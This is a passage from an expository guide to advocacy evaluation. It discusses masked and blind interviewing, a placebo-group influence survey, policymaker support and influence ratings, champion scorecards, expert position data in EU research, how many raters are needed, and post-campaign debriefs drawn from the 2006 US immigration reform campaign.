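BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* describes interviews in which neither the field researchers nor the people they interview know which project is under study. The developers call this double "blindfolding" rather than "blinding" because people agree to it and can take the blindfold off at any time. An analyst who did none of the interviews then sorts the causes that people gave for each change. If farmers mention a project's seeds unprompted as a reason for eating better, this is much stronger evidence than a yes to a direct question.

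At the end, the evaluators reveal the project. Remnant (2017), who helped develop the method, described "unblindfolding" workshops that bring researchers, project staff and, where possible, respondents together to discuss the findings. Copestake (2021) reported in *Cracking Causality in Complex Policy Contexts* that the group had carried out more than 50 studies in 20 countries by 2021.

The developers examined the effect of masking in *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation of international development* (Copestake, Allan and colleagues, 2018), which draws on pilot studies in Ethiopia and Malawi. They masked the interviews, then removed the blindfolds in stages to check the evidence. They concluded that these steps can make the findings more credible, and that evaluators can deal with the ethical objections by being open about the process. This is a reasoned judgement by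 people with a lot of experience of the method, but they were reflecting on a case study of their own design. Their conclusion supports masking as a sensible precaution, but to measure how much bias it removes, they would have had to interview comparable households with and without the blindfold and compare how often each group credited the project.

QuIP is also only loosely comparable to bellwether interviews. It conceals a project from people who may have benefited from it and may want more, whereas a bellwether study conceals an issue from people who mostly want nothing from the evaluator. The main danger with bellwethers is that they will prepare, which makes them better informed but no less candid. Masking probably helps in both cases, but evidence that it reduces one kind of bias doesn't show that it reduces the other.

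Some leaders will guess the topic anyway, particularly if they recognise the evaluator's name and know its clients. Interviewers could ask at the end what the leader thought the study was about. If 15 of 40 guess correctly, the evaluator can check whether those 15 named the issue more often than the rest. A higher rate would not prove that guessing caused the mentions, since people who already have preschool on their minds are more likely to guess it. If the two groups named the issue about equally often, the evaluator has less reason to worry.

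### Hiding the topic from interviewers

In an ordinary bellwether study, the interviewer knows which issue is being evaluated. Medical Xpress (2016) reported an experiment on a similar problem in police work, in which nearly 350 people played witnesses or interviewers. Each witness watched one of two crime videos. Beforehand, some interviewers read an accurate summary of the case, others read an inaccurate one, and the "blind" interviewers read nothing. Interviewers with accurate summaries stopped before they had collected all the details. The blind interviewers recorded more details in their reports.

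*"Blind" interviewing*, the academic paper on the experiment, found that blind interviewers were more likely to begin with a question that did not suggest an answer. After that first question, blind and non-blind interviewers behaved much alike.

In a bellwether interview, the measure of salience depends entirely on the first question. Evaluators write that question in advance, which reduces the risk of prompting, but interviewers still decide how to follow up on a vague reply. If a leader says "education", an interviewer who knows that the client cares about preschool may ask "Do you mean the early years?", while one who doesn't know would ask "What about it?" At almost no cost, an evaluation firm could give interviewers the topic in a sealed envelope, to open after they have written down the first answers.

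The experiment is only a partial guide to bellwether interviews. A witness's account of a crime video can be checked against the video, but there is no correct list of top issues to check a leader's answer against. The people in the experiment were also role-playing, and professional interviewers may be better at keeping what they know out of their questions.

### A survey that included a group with no influence

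Advocacy evaluators also ask insiders which groups were influential. People who are unsure may give a middling score to any organisation that sounds plausible, and an ordinary survey can't show how much of a score comes from such guesses. In the Brookings Institution report *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015) addressed this by adding a placebo, an organisation that had played no part.

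They studied three bills. Louisiana's 2012 bill extended school vouchers, which pay private school fees with public money, from New Orleans to the whole state. North Carolina's 2013 bill changed the rules for charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Tennessee's bill would have created vouchers for poor children in the state's worst schools, but its sponsor withdrew it in 2014. In each state they sent a survey to legislators and to political insiders whom they expected to have first-hand knowledge of the bill.

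| State | Fate of the bill | Legislators who replied | Insiders who replied | Placebo's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Passed | 29 of 142 | 43 of 52 | About 2.5 |
| Tennessee | Withdrawn | 20 of 119 | 57 of 131 | 1.7 |
| North Carolina | Passed in weaker form | 38 of 163 | 40 of 100 | About 2.5 |

Respondents rated five or six real advocacy groups and the placebo from 1 to 7. In Tennessee and North Carolina, 1 meant no influence and 7 meant major influence, and respondents gave separate ratings for influence on the bill's content, on support for it and on opposition to it. In Louisiana, the first state studied, 1 meant "least influential", which does not necessarily mean no influence.

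The placebo was called Road to Educational Achievement, or REACH. The researchers described it as fictional, but according to a note in their report, they had shortened the name of a real Pennsylvania group that took no part in any of the three campaigns. Someone who followed school choice nationally might have recognised the name. In the two later states, the researchers added a second placebo to test whether the name affected the rating, but they did not report its scores.

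The placebo averaged 2.26 across the three states, well above the bottom of the scale, so the researchers subtracted the placebo's average rating from each real group's. Groups in favour of school choice averaged 2.25 points above the placebo, and groups against it averaged 1.15 points above.

The correction matters most for the losing side. In Louisiana and North Carolina, where the bills passed, respondents gave the opposing groups raw ratings of about 3, two points above the bottom of the scale. They gave the placebo, a group that had done nothing, about 2.5, so it accounted for roughly three quarters of the opponents' apparent influence. The remaining half point was still statistically significant. On the content of North Carolina's bill alone, the opponents were rated no higher than the placebo.

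Subtracting the placebo's score assumes that respondents inflate every group's score by the same amount, which is doubtful. A legislator who has never heard of REACH has to guess, but he may know the teachers' union well enough not to. Subtracting the placebo's score from the union's would then correct for guessing that did not happen. The placebo is more useful for adjusting the scores of obscure groups than those of famous ones, and Whitehurst and colleagues were probably too confident in saying that it gave them a scale with a true zero.

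They also checked whether the ratings depended on who gave them. Legislators and other insiders did not differ significantly in how they rated either side. Supporters and opponents of the bills mostly agreed too, except in Tennessee, where school choice supporters, who had lost, rated the losing groups more highly than opponents did. The researchers concluded that future surveys could leave out legislators, who are harder to reach. But only 87 of 424 legislators had replied, and the Tennessee comparison included just 16 of them, so a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. The legislators who answered may also have been the ones who knew the issue best.

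Respondents gave winners more credit than losers where a bill passed, and the researchers took this as evidence that the ratings were valid. Hindsight could also explain the difference. People who know which side won may assume that its advocates were effective, even if the governor would have pushed the bill through without them. A placebo cannot reveal this bias, because it belongs to neither side and so gets no credit for winning. To detect this bias, evaluators would have to compare ratings collected before and after the vote.

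The ratings also did not clearly separate different kinds of influence. One North Carolina group said it had worked only on the content of the bill, but respondents gave it similar scores for influencing the content and for increasing support. In interviews about how the bill took shape, leaders of advocacy groups often described their own organisation as the main force behind it, while legislators often credited several organisations.

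The Walton Family Foundation, which gives large sums to education advocacy groups, paid for the study. According to the report, the foundation had no other involvement.

### What this leaves untested for bellwethers

The Brookings survey is the most directly relevant evidence for evaluators of bellwether interviews, because its respondents were legislators and people who worked around them. It shows that such people give some credit to organisations they cannot have seen at work. It does not test masking, because it named and summarised the bill, or unprompted answers, because it listed every group.

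Bellwether interviewers could use a placebo when they ask how familiar leaders are with a policy. Suppose 30 of 40 leaders say they know about the preschool plan, and 10 of the 40 say they know about an invented plan. If a quarter of people claim to know a policy they have never heard of, the 30 are made up of everyone who really knows the preschool plan plus a quarter of those who don't. If *k* is the share who really know it,

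*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*) = 0.75

which gives *k* = 0.67, or about 27 leaders. Simply subtracting the placebo's 10 would give 20, which is too low, because it takes away false claims on behalf of people who know the plan and have no need to make one. The opening question needs no placebo, since a leader cannot volunteer an issue that an evaluator has made up.

To test masking itself, an evaluator could name the issue in a randomly chosen half of the invitations, keep the other half general, and compare how many people in each group name the issue first. Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps because there are too few bellwethers. If 15 percent of leaders who received the general invitation named the issue first, and 35 percent of those told the issue did, an evaluator would need about 73 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Some state capitals may not have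 146 people who would qualify. One funder could run the same experiment in several states and combine the results, if it was willing to spoil half of its interviews in each state by naming the issue in advance.

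## Scoring individual policymakers' support and influence

A bellwether study can show that leaders are thinking about an issue, but an advocate with a bill before the legislature also needs to know which members will work for the bill, which will fight it, and which have enough power to affect the outcome. Policymaker ratings turn what advocates already know about individual members into numbers that evaluators can compare from year to year.

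Coffman and Reed describe one use of the method in a state they leave unnamed at the request of the advocates and funders. Each year, advocates scored every member of both houses of the legislature, along with county superintendents, sheriffs and big-city mayors in the communities where the campaign was active. The evaluators added each person's party, district, committees, caucuses and sex to see, for example, whether support was growing in only one party. Because the state is unnamed, nobody outside the evaluation can compare the ratings with what those legislators later did.

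### The three scales

Raters give each policymaker a score for support and another for influence, and then score their own confidence in those two ratings.

| Score | Support for the issue | Influence over it | Rater's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence of speaking or acting for it; includes opponents | Meets none or one of six criteria | A guess from third-hand or unreliable information |
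| 2 | Has shown a favourable view, for instance in a private conversation | Meets at least two | A fairly informed guess from consistent sources |
| 3 | Occasionally does more than vote for it: speaks at hearings, encourages colleagues, takes part in budget talks | Meets three or four, or sits on a key committee | Direct contact, or a trusted source |
| 4 | Has a well-known reputation as a champion and regularly takes the lead | Meets five or six, or holds a formal leadership post, or chairs a key committee | (no score of 4) |

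The six criteria for influence are membership of the majority party, expertise in the subject, seniority, a reputation for getting things done, a seat on a key committee, and a formal leadership position. Most of these describe a person's standing, not what she has achieved with it. Political scientists have also tried to measure results. The Batten School's *How Effective Is Your Member of Congress?* explains a score for members of the US House based on every bill a member has sponsored, how far it got, and how important it was. A senior member who never passes anything would score low. But the score covers all subjects at once and doesn't count blocking other members' bills, which may be the kind of influence an advocate most needs to know about.

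At least three to five advocates or other informed people rate each policymaker. They either discuss the policymaker and agree on a score, or score separately and take the average. Separate scoring is safer because in a meeting a junior organiser may defer to the coalition's chief lobbyist, and the notes will then show agreement that did not exist. Raters can still meet afterwards to discuss their differences, as long as the evaluator keeps the original scores.

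Coffman and Reed say that evaluators then compute composite ratings, but they give no formula. The simplest is an average. Suppose five advocates score a state senator's support as 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3. The average is 14 / 5 = 2.8. Now suppose their confidence scores, in the same order, are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. To give more weight to the people who know more, multiply each support score by the rater's confidence, add up the results, and divide by the total confidence:

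(2×3 + 3×3 + 2×2 + 4×1 + 3×1) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 26 / 10 = 2.6

The score falls because the advocate who rated the senator a champion was guessing. Weighting a confidence of 3 three times as heavily as a confidence of 1 is arbitrary, but it makes little difference here. It matters more that one advocate thinks the senator leads on the issue while two think she has only spoken favorably in private. The evaluator should ask the first advocate what he has seen.

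Support and influence are harder to combine. Multiplying them gives the same score to a committee chair who opposes the bill (1 × 4 = 4) and a powerless champion (4 × 1 = 4). For a whole chamber, an average of members' support scores, weighted by their influence, makes more sense. But this average still treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although going from silence to a friendly word is surely easier than going from occasional help to leadership. A count of members at each level avoids that assumption and is easier for a funder to understand.

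### Silence, opposition and ignorance

A support score of 1 means "no evidence" that the person has spoken or acted in favour, and it explicitly includes opposition. In the example of the road outside the primary school, suppose a councillor spends the spring calling the redesign a waste of money, then stops attacking it after the parents walk him along the road. His score is 1 both before and after. The ratings would not show the main achievement of a campaign that is trying to reduce opposition, as many are. They would also not show a backlash in which five silent councillors became opponents.

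A councillor whom no advocate has ever spoken to also scores 1, since the raters have no evidence about her. If one of them later meets her and learns that she has always favoured the scheme, her score rises to 2 although she hasn't changed her mind. This could easily happen across a whole legislature, because a new campaign meets more members over its first few years. The average support score would then rise because the advocates knew more. Raters need at least two more options, "opposed" and "don't know".

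A score of 2 is also unreliable, because a friendly remark in a small meeting is enough to earn it. Coffman and Reed's example of the lowest level of confidence is a policymaker or aide who claims to "love the issue" in a small meeting where they feel pressure to be positive. Many 2s will therefore rest on weak evidence, and a rise in the number of members scoring 2 shows little unless the confidence scores rise too.

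A member who always votes for the bill but never speaks about it does not qualify for a 3, which requires action beyond voting. Evaluators should not use the scale to count final votes, because a quiet supporter's yes counts as much as a champion's.

### Members who changed their minds and members who were replaced

An election can raise both support and influence scores without anyone being persuaded. Suppose advocates rate the members of a six-seat chamber before and after an election in which seats 5 and 6 change party, giving the other party the majority.

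| Seat | What happened | Support before | Support after | Influence before | Influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same member; loses the chair of a key committee but stays on it | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Same member; drops into the minority | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Same member; joins the majority | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Same member; becomes chair of the key committee | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | New member replaces the old one | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
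| 6 | New member replaces the old one | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The support scores total 13 before the election and 17 after it, so average support rises from 2.17 to 2.83. New members account for three of the four extra points. Only the member in seat 2 changed position, which added the other point, or 0.17 of the 0.67 rise in the average. Reporting that "average support rose by two thirds of a point" would be accurate, but readers would probably think advocates had won people over.

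Weighting support by influence makes the problem worse. Among the four members who kept their seats, the weighted average was 28 / 12 = 2.33 before the election and 34 / 12 = 2.83 after it. Only one of them changed position. If none had, the average would still have risen to 32 / 12 = 2.67, because a champion became a committee chair and an opponent stopped being one. Two thirds of the rise therefore came from the change of majority.

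To measure persuasion, an evaluator should compare the same members' support over time and hold their influence scores at the original values. The evaluator should use the new chamber's scores to judge the bill's prospects, regardless of who caused the change. Ratings of the US Congress taken before and after the November 2026 elections will need both calculations.

Even the member in seat 2 may not have been persuaded. He might have liked the bill for years and found it easier to say so once his party no longer ran the chamber. The evaluator can use the ratings to identify him as the person to ask about, but still has to find out why his rating changed.

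### Advocates as judges of their own work

The people who rate policymakers are often the people whose work the evaluator is assessing, and some evaluators count this as a strength. LFA Group's *Advocacy Evaluation Mini-Toolkit* (2013) is a guide for organisations too busy for the methods that outside evaluators use. LFA Group argues that advocates can often measure interim progress simply by collecting data from themselves and their partners, because they are "on the inside". The guide contains scales from 1 to 7 on which advocates record their own progress, with a date and a comment on what helped or got in the way. On the salience scale, 1 means the target audience does not perceive the problem, and 7 means a large majority perceives it, including many people in a key constituency.

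This is reasonable for a group deciding whom to visit next, since it gains nothing by fooling itself. When a foundation uses the same scores to decide whether to renew a grant, the group has an incentive to score low in the first year and high in the last. Honest advocates can also inflate later scores without meaning to. Someone who has spent a year trying to win over a senator will tend to remember her encouraging remarks, which senators make readily. Weighting scores by confidence may make this worse, because the advocate with the closest relationship will be the most confident and may also be the most hopeful.

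The obvious remedy is to ask other people as well. In the education survey by Whitehurst and colleagues, supporters and opponents of a bill mostly agreed about which groups had influence, so including a few lobbyists from the other side may disrupt the ratings less than one might expect. First 5 LA's *ECE PAF Year 1 Evaluation Report 2017-2018* (2021), an evaluation of early-childhood advocacy by a public agency in Los Angeles County, lists a survey of legislative consultants and an analysis of legislators' websites among its evidence on policy outcomes. Consultants, the staff who advise California lawmakers on policy, see members at work when advocates are not in the room, but they may be protective of the members they serve.

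Evaluators can also ask raters to write down the evidence for every score of 3 or 4. These scores describe actions that usually leave a record, such as a speech, a quotation in the press or a question at a hearing. Someone outside the campaign could then score the same evidence without knowing which year it came from.

### Counting what policymakers do

The Aspen Institute's evaluation programme took that idea further by replacing the overall judgement with a list of actions. Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro (2010) claimed in *Champions and "Champion-ness"* that their scorecard offered "reasonably objective measurement of observable actions" by potential champions. Evaluators agree with the client on which actions matter and how many points each is worth, then record what each policymaker has done and track changes in the total.

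In *Advocacy Evaluation*, Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012) published a sample scorecard that gives members of Congress from 1 to 5 points for each of 21 actions. Attending an event on the issue earns 1 point, signing a letter to policymakers 2, speaking at an event 3, and calling on international agencies for more money 4. Urging influential agency officials to adopt the right policies earns 5, as does convening a conference of policymakers. The points reflect the judgement of a hypothetical client, and some seem odd. For example, a member gets 3 for giving an interview to the national press but only 2 for writing an article for it, which usually takes more commitment. The article describing the scorecard says that sponsoring legislation earns the most points, but the sample doesn't include that action.

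Counting actions makes the scores easier to check, since two people with the same press cuttings should get nearly the same total. But totals favour visible actions. A member who attends an event, posts about the issue, signs a letter, joins a press release and writes an article collects 8 points, while one who privately persuades an agency head to change a rule gets 5, and only if somebody tells the evaluator. Scores also depend on how many opportunities members have to act. If advocates organise twice as many events this year, scores will rise even if members' support hasn't grown.

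Like the 1-to-4 scale, the scorecard does not measure opposition. Opponents can even earn points on several lines, such as 1 for attending an event on the issue and 2 for taking a leadership post that requires work on it. Evaluators also have to count actions over a fixed period, because a running total can only grow.

Other organisations have adapted the approach. *Advocacy Scorecards* (2021), from the international aid organisation CARE, describes a scorecard developed with Aspen that records a government official's support alongside the activities advocates carried out to win it. Seeing the two together helps a campaign notice when repeated meetings have not increased an official's support. The scorecard is weaker evidence that meetings caused an increase, because advocates naturally spend more time on officials who are already becoming more supportive. Itad, a British consultancy, suggests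 scoring champions on influence, alignment, commitment and capability against a baseline, and found that a small organisation can keep track of about 30 people. Partners In Health, a medical charity, uses a "Champion Scale" adapted from the anti-poverty group RESULTS and aims to move members of Congress up it step by step. Evaluators of nuclear policy funding have also used a congressional scorecard.

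It is still unclear whether these scores predict new laws. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen themselves listed "Is cultivating champions a worthwhile approach?" among the field's unanswered questions.

### Did California's preschool champions double?

The Packard Foundation marked the end of its preschool programme with a graphic, *Early Childhood Education in California*, which includes the claim that "Legislative champions doubled from 2003 to 2012". It gives no number for either year, no definition of a champion, and no rule for counting them. The foundation names several sources for the graphic but does not say which of them produced the champion count. The rule may be in one of the foundation's evaluation reports, but it is not in the published abstract of the first, by Coffman and colleagues.

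Without the numbers, a reader cannot tell whether champions went from 5 to 10 or from 30 to 60 in a legislature of 120 members. If it was 5 to 10, the result could depend on how the evaluators rated a few legislators on the border between "supportive" and "champion". If nobody rated legislators until after 2003, the baseline for that year also relies on memory, and people tend to remember fewer champions from before they had met all the legislators.

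Turnover among legislators probably accounts for much of the increase in champions, whatever its size. Under California's term limits, nobody could have sat in the Assembly continuously from 2003 to 2012, and a few members could have stayed in the legislature only by moving to the Senate. Most of the 2012 champions must therefore have been people who were not in the legislature in 2003. Advocates may have recruited them after they arrived, which would be an achievement given how often champions leave. Or voters may have elected more people who already cared about preschool. A list of champions by year, with the date each took office and what each had done, would help to separate these two explanations.

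### Informants' scores for European negotiators

The most thoroughly studied academic counterpart to policymaker ratings is the Decision-making in the European Union dataset, which Robert Thomson and other political scientists assembled. It covers controversial laws that the European Commission proposes and that member states' governments, meeting in the Council, negotiate with the elected European Parliament. The second version covers 125 proposals.

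The researchers held long interviews with key informants, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations. Each informant picked out the most contested issues in a proposal and described the most extreme positions on each, which became 0 and 100 on a scale. The informant then placed every government, the Parliament, the Commission, the existing law and the final outcome on that scale. The data also include salience scores, which measure how much each participant cared about the issue.

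This design fixes the main flaw in the 1-to-4 support scale because it puts opposition at one end of the position scale and scores indifference separately. One way to combine position and salience is to subtract 50 from the position, multiply by salience, and divide by 500, which gives a number from −10 to 10. For the school road, a position of 0 could mean leaving it alone and 100 a full redesign. Two councillors at 10 would both score 1 on Coffman and Reed's scale. If one cares intensely, with a salience of 90, the combined score is (10 − 50) × 90 / 500 = −7.2. If the other hardly cares, with a salience of 10, it is −0.8.

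The combined formula comes from Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* (2014), which is also the main critique of the data. Thomson described the project's reliability and validity checks in a 2011 book. Checks against documents can catch mistakes about official positions, and second informants can show how far insiders disagree. But the data include no margin of error for individual positions, and Slapin argued that this had misled researchers about who held power. He also pointed out that many issues were really yes-or-no choices, with everyone at 0 or 100, so the scale looks more precise than it is.

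He argues that the Council's position is usually an average of many governments' positions, so individual errors partly cancel out. The Parliament and the Commission each have just one score, so their errors remain. When researchers use these positions to explain outcomes, the poorly measured participants look weaker than they are.

Slapin simulated 150 issues on which a seven-member Council and the Parliament had exactly equal power, and added random error with a standard deviation of 8 points to every position. The Parliament's recorded position was off by 6.4 points on average, but the Council's by only 2.4. A standard analysis found the Council more powerful in 92 percent of 1,000 runs.

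In the real data, the Council's estimated influence was more than four times that of the Parliament or the Commission. Slapin reanalysed the data by deliberately adding more error, measuring how the estimates shrank, and extrapolating back to zero error. This roughly doubled the estimates for the Parliament and the Commission. He assumed an error about as large as the entire spread of those two bodies' positions, which would leave almost no real variation to measure, but he reported that other error sizes gave similar results.

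Slapin also tested whether such data could identify the right theory of bargaining. He simulated negotiations in which one side made take-it-or-leave-it offers, then compared that theory with one in which the sides compromise. The true theory came out ahead in 77 percent of runs when the error was 4 points, but in less than 2 percent when it was 8 points. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied, in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, that this result came from an unrealistic assumption about how positions are distributed. They argued that with simulated data closer to the real distributions, the true theory would have come out ahead even if the errors were large. Their reply defends the earlier tests of bargaining theories more directly than the estimates of each body's power, for which the arithmetic of averaging still holds.

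Advocacy evaluators can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose eight advocates rate every party leader, but only one rates each junior member. If the evaluator then finds that leaders' support predicts which bills pass and junior members' support does not, this may be partly because the leaders' scores contain less error.

### How many raters are enough

Political scientists have asked experts to place parties on scales for decades, and they have checked the results more carefully than advocacy evaluators have checked theirs. In *Evaluating Expert Judgements*, Marks and Steenbergen defended the validity of their own survey of national parties' positions on European integration and proposed methods for testing other surveys. Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues examined the reliability of expert surveys from 2002 and 2006 and compared them with party manifestos and two other expert surveys.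 Whitefield and colleagues (2007) found a "remarkable overlap" between two surveys of the same parties in Central and Eastern Europe, where experts might have been expected to struggle because party systems were young. Two groups of experts can share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between their scores and what parties do.

Coffman and Reed give no calculation behind their minimum of three to five raters. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, shows what the right number depends on. Let *r* be the reliability of one rater's scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between policymakers. The reliability of an average of *n* raters is then

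*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.4, three raters give a reliability of 0.67, five give 0.77 and ten give 0.87. If *r* is 0.7, three raters give 0.88, slightly better than ten raters at 0.4. An evaluator can estimate *r* from the first round of separate scores and then decide whether to recruit more raters or clarify the scale. Ecker and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, similarly found that disagreement among experts did more than the number of experts to explain why their estimates differed from other measures.

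The formula assumes that raters make separate mistakes, which is doubtful for members of one coalition. If all five advocates rely on the same aide's exaggerated account of a senator, their average score will be as wrong as any single score, and their agreement will make it look reliable. Five raters with different sources are therefore more useful than ten who attend the same weekly call.

Experts who rate parties also have an easier job, because parties publish manifestos and have reputations that outlast their leaders, whereas a second-term state legislator may have said almost nothing in public about preschool. The nearest academic parallel to rating individuals is an American election study, described in UC Davis' *Report to Respondents Phase II*. Its researchers chose 100 congressional districts at random and added 55 that they expected to be competitive in 2006. They asked observers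 in these districts about House candidates' skills, traits and issue positions, and followed the same districts until 2010.

These surveys deal mainly with positions. Salience, or how much a policymaker cares about an issue, seems harder to measure. Warntjen (2012), in *Measuring salience in EU legislative politics*, compared scores from expert interviews, text analysis and media coverage for a large number of European proposals and found that they often differed. Raters who correctly report that a senator supports a bill may still be wrong about how much she cares, so evaluators should collect the two scores separately and check each against a different kind of evidence.

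## Debriefs held soon after a burst of advocacy

A rating can show that a senator moved from "somewhat supportive" to "supportive", but not what happened in between. The advocates who dealt with her office are most likely to know, but they are hardest to reach during the campaign's busiest period. An intense-period debrief collects their accounts soon after that period ends, before they forget dates and details.

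### The immigration campaign of 2006

The Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform brought together immigrant groups, religious organisations, trade unions and policy groups in the United States. It wanted Congress to give undocumented immigrants, then about 12 million people, a path to citizenship as part of a wider reform. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation based in Bermuda, began funding the coalition in 2004. According to the foundation's *Evaluating the Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform*, it also awarded Innovation Network $184,000 in 2005 to monitor the campaign for 24 months and draw lessons from it. The evaluators therefore depended on the same funder as the coalition.

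Innovation Network reported in Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluations to Watch* (2007) that it had planned to use interviews, surveys and documents, and to limit demands on busy advocates by relying on media coverage, polls, and records of legislation and field activities. As events sped up, the evaluators also monitored meetings and conference calls and read hundreds of emails.

In December 2005 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made illegal entry a felony and built a wall along at least 700 miles of the Mexican border. In the spring of 2006, hundreds of thousands of immigrants and their supporters marched in cities across the country, and senators from both parties agreed on a compromise that the coalition supported. Innovation Network judged that this opened a legislative window of three to six months.

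The evaluators thought it "unthinkable" to ask the coalition's leaders for interviews during those months, and afterward everyone in the campaign was exhausted. The emails and meetings had not captured the many different versions of what happened, especially in the coalition's dealings with policymakers and their staff. This was a serious gap, because those dealings were the work most likely to have affected the bill.

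### The protocol

The evaluators responded by writing a set of questions for key people to answer shortly after an intense period of advocacy. A small advisory group from the campaign helped them identify such periods and anticipate new ones, so that they could invite participants in time. The participants, and to some extent the questions, could change with each period. Innovation Network did not specify how many days "shortly after" meant.

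Coffman and Reed list four things a debrief captures and five sample questions. The table matches the questions to those four things and gives answers that someone in the parents' group might offer after the council votes on the road outside the school.

| What the debrief captures | Sample questions, paraphrased | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public mood and political context | What events set off this period? | A car hit a pupil on 4 March, and the local paper covered it for a week |
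| What happened and how the campaign responded, especially behind closed doors | How did the group choose its response? Who was responsible, and how did partners find out? | On 20 March a council officer told our chair privately that there was no money for a full redesign, so she accepted a cheaper one. The cycling club heard the next day |
| Views of the outcome | What was the outcome, and was it good or bad? | The council voted for the cheaper scheme. We were pleased, but the cycling club was not |
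| What the campaign might do differently | What worked, what could have gone better, and what will you take from this? | We should have told the cycling club before agreeing |

The council's minutes would record only the vote, not that the group dropped its main demand because of a phone call or that this annoyed an ally.

The evaluators devised the debrief partly to fill the gap in information about dealings with policymakers, but none of the five sample questions covers whom the advocates met or what anyone said. For each contact, an evaluator should ask when it took place, who was present, what the advocates requested, what the official replied (as close to word for word as possible), and who else could confirm it.

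LFA Group later adapted the debrief for advocates to run themselves. Groups that cannot pay an evaluator can use this version, but they lose the person most likely to ask an awkward follow-up question. The wording also changed. Coffman and Reed ask what events triggered the intense period, while one of LFA Group's six discussion points is "Advocate actions contributing to the opening of the policy window". People who answer that will look for something they did, even if the window would have opened without them.

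### Separate interviews or a group discussion

Innovation Network had planned to hold focus groups, but found that the best format depended on the state of the coalition. In the spring of 2006, the coalition was on the offensive, supporting the Senate compromise, and its members were divided and uncomfortable with one another. The evaluators concluded that individual interviews would produce better and more candid information at such times. By late summer and autumn, the House and Senate were deadlocked over their different bills, and the coalition was on the defensive and more united. A focus group then seemed comfortable for members and likely to work well.

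A campaign to pass a bill has to decide what to give up, and its members do not all lose the same things. Parts of the immigration movement thought that the Senate bill treated immigrants too much like criminals and set unrealistic conditions for legal status. A member who believes that a colleague conceded too much may not want to say so in front of that colleague, particularly if they have to lobby together the following month. Members of a campaign to stop a bill have fewer concessions to blame each other for. But in a group discussion, one person's account reminds others of what they did, and they can correct each other's dates.

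A dispute over money probably made the spring harder too. *Advocacy, Politics, & Philanthropy* (Morariu, Athanasiades and Pankaj, 2015), a review of ten years of immigration campaigns for Innovation Network, reports a "near split" in the coalition in 2006 over how it decided which member organisations would receive funds. If that dispute explains much of the discomfort, individual interviews would have been the better choice whatever the coalition's legislative strategy.

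The finding comes from one coalition in two periods, and the evaluators do not report trying both formats in the same period. It is best treated as a reason to find out how divided the members are before choosing a format. A coalition on the defensive may still be divided over whether to accept a weaker version of a harmful bill. An evaluator who is unsure can interview people separately, then bring them together to settle the order of events without revealing who criticised whom.

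### What a prompt account preserves

A debrief records the order of events, private conversations, and the reasons for decisions, all of which are easy to lose. Suppose the council's engineer suggests narrowing the school road on 10 March and the parents endorse the idea on 12 March. A year later, some parents may sincerely remember proposing it. Notes from a debrief in April would probably show the correct order.

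Morariu and colleagues' work shows that a late account can add information but can also get things wrong. They collected their data between October 2013 and October 2014, seven to eight years after the marches, through 41 interviews with 38 people, a survey of past grantees, and Atlantic's grant documents. The 2007 article had mentioned division and discomfort, but the later report openly described organisations trying to gain control of the coalition's money. People may be franker once a campaign has ended and its funder is leaving the field, although they may have told the evaluators the same things privately in 2006.

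The later report is less convincing about causes. Morariu and colleagues wrote that the actions of Atlantic and the coalition "led to the opening of the policy windows in Congress". The 2007 article described windows as the product of external events, political and economic conditions, and the dealings of many players, which advocates cannot adequately predict or control. The later report also contains evidence for rival explanations, since it describes the House bill as a catalyst for the marches, which local groups largely led with help from radio DJs. When Atlantic made its first grant in 2004, it expected that no window would open before 2006. Because it formed that expectation before the coalition had done any work, the window's opening on schedule is weak evidence that the coalition opened it. The campaign may still have helped. If the leaders' answers about what set off the spring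 of 2006 were available, readers could see whether the leaders credited themselves at the time.

An account given soon after the events may still be biased. In *The Defeat of Immigration Reform in the U.S*, written for Atlantic some weeks after the Senate failed to pass a second immigration bill in 2007, LaMarche called the work of the leading groups "nothing short of heroic". By then the foundation had granted $13.2 million to the coalition and other groups. Coalition members also had their own interests. The 2007 article listed growing competition for leadership of the movement among the features of the spring of 2006, so participants may have used a debrief to claim credit for the marches.

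Advocates are also badly placed to judge an issue's salience or framing outside the campaign. They have just spent weeks with people working on the same bill, so they will think everyone was talking about it. In the spring of 2006 they would have been right, because every major American news outlet was covering immigration. But a funder would want to know how much of that attention remained in the winter, and bellwether interviews would be a better way to find out than a debrief.

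The choice of participants can also bias the account. Innovation Network wanted people from different "spheres of influence" around decision makers, and thought the debrief was especially useful for learning from the inner circle what happened behind the scenes. But the inner circle in Washington may know little about why a local radio station urged its listeners to march. Evaluators who rely on it will tend to explain the whole period by what happened in Washington.

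In the 2007 article, Innovation Network included no excerpt from a debrief and did not report checking any account against another source. It ended the article by saying that use in other campaigns would show whether the method could be applied more widely.

### Research on after-action reviews

Coffman and Reed compare the debrief to the after-action review, which the US Army has used for decades to improve performance. There is much more research on these reviews than on advocacy debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined the results of 31 studies, containing 46 separate samples and 2,136 participating individuals or teams, in the meta-analysis *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*

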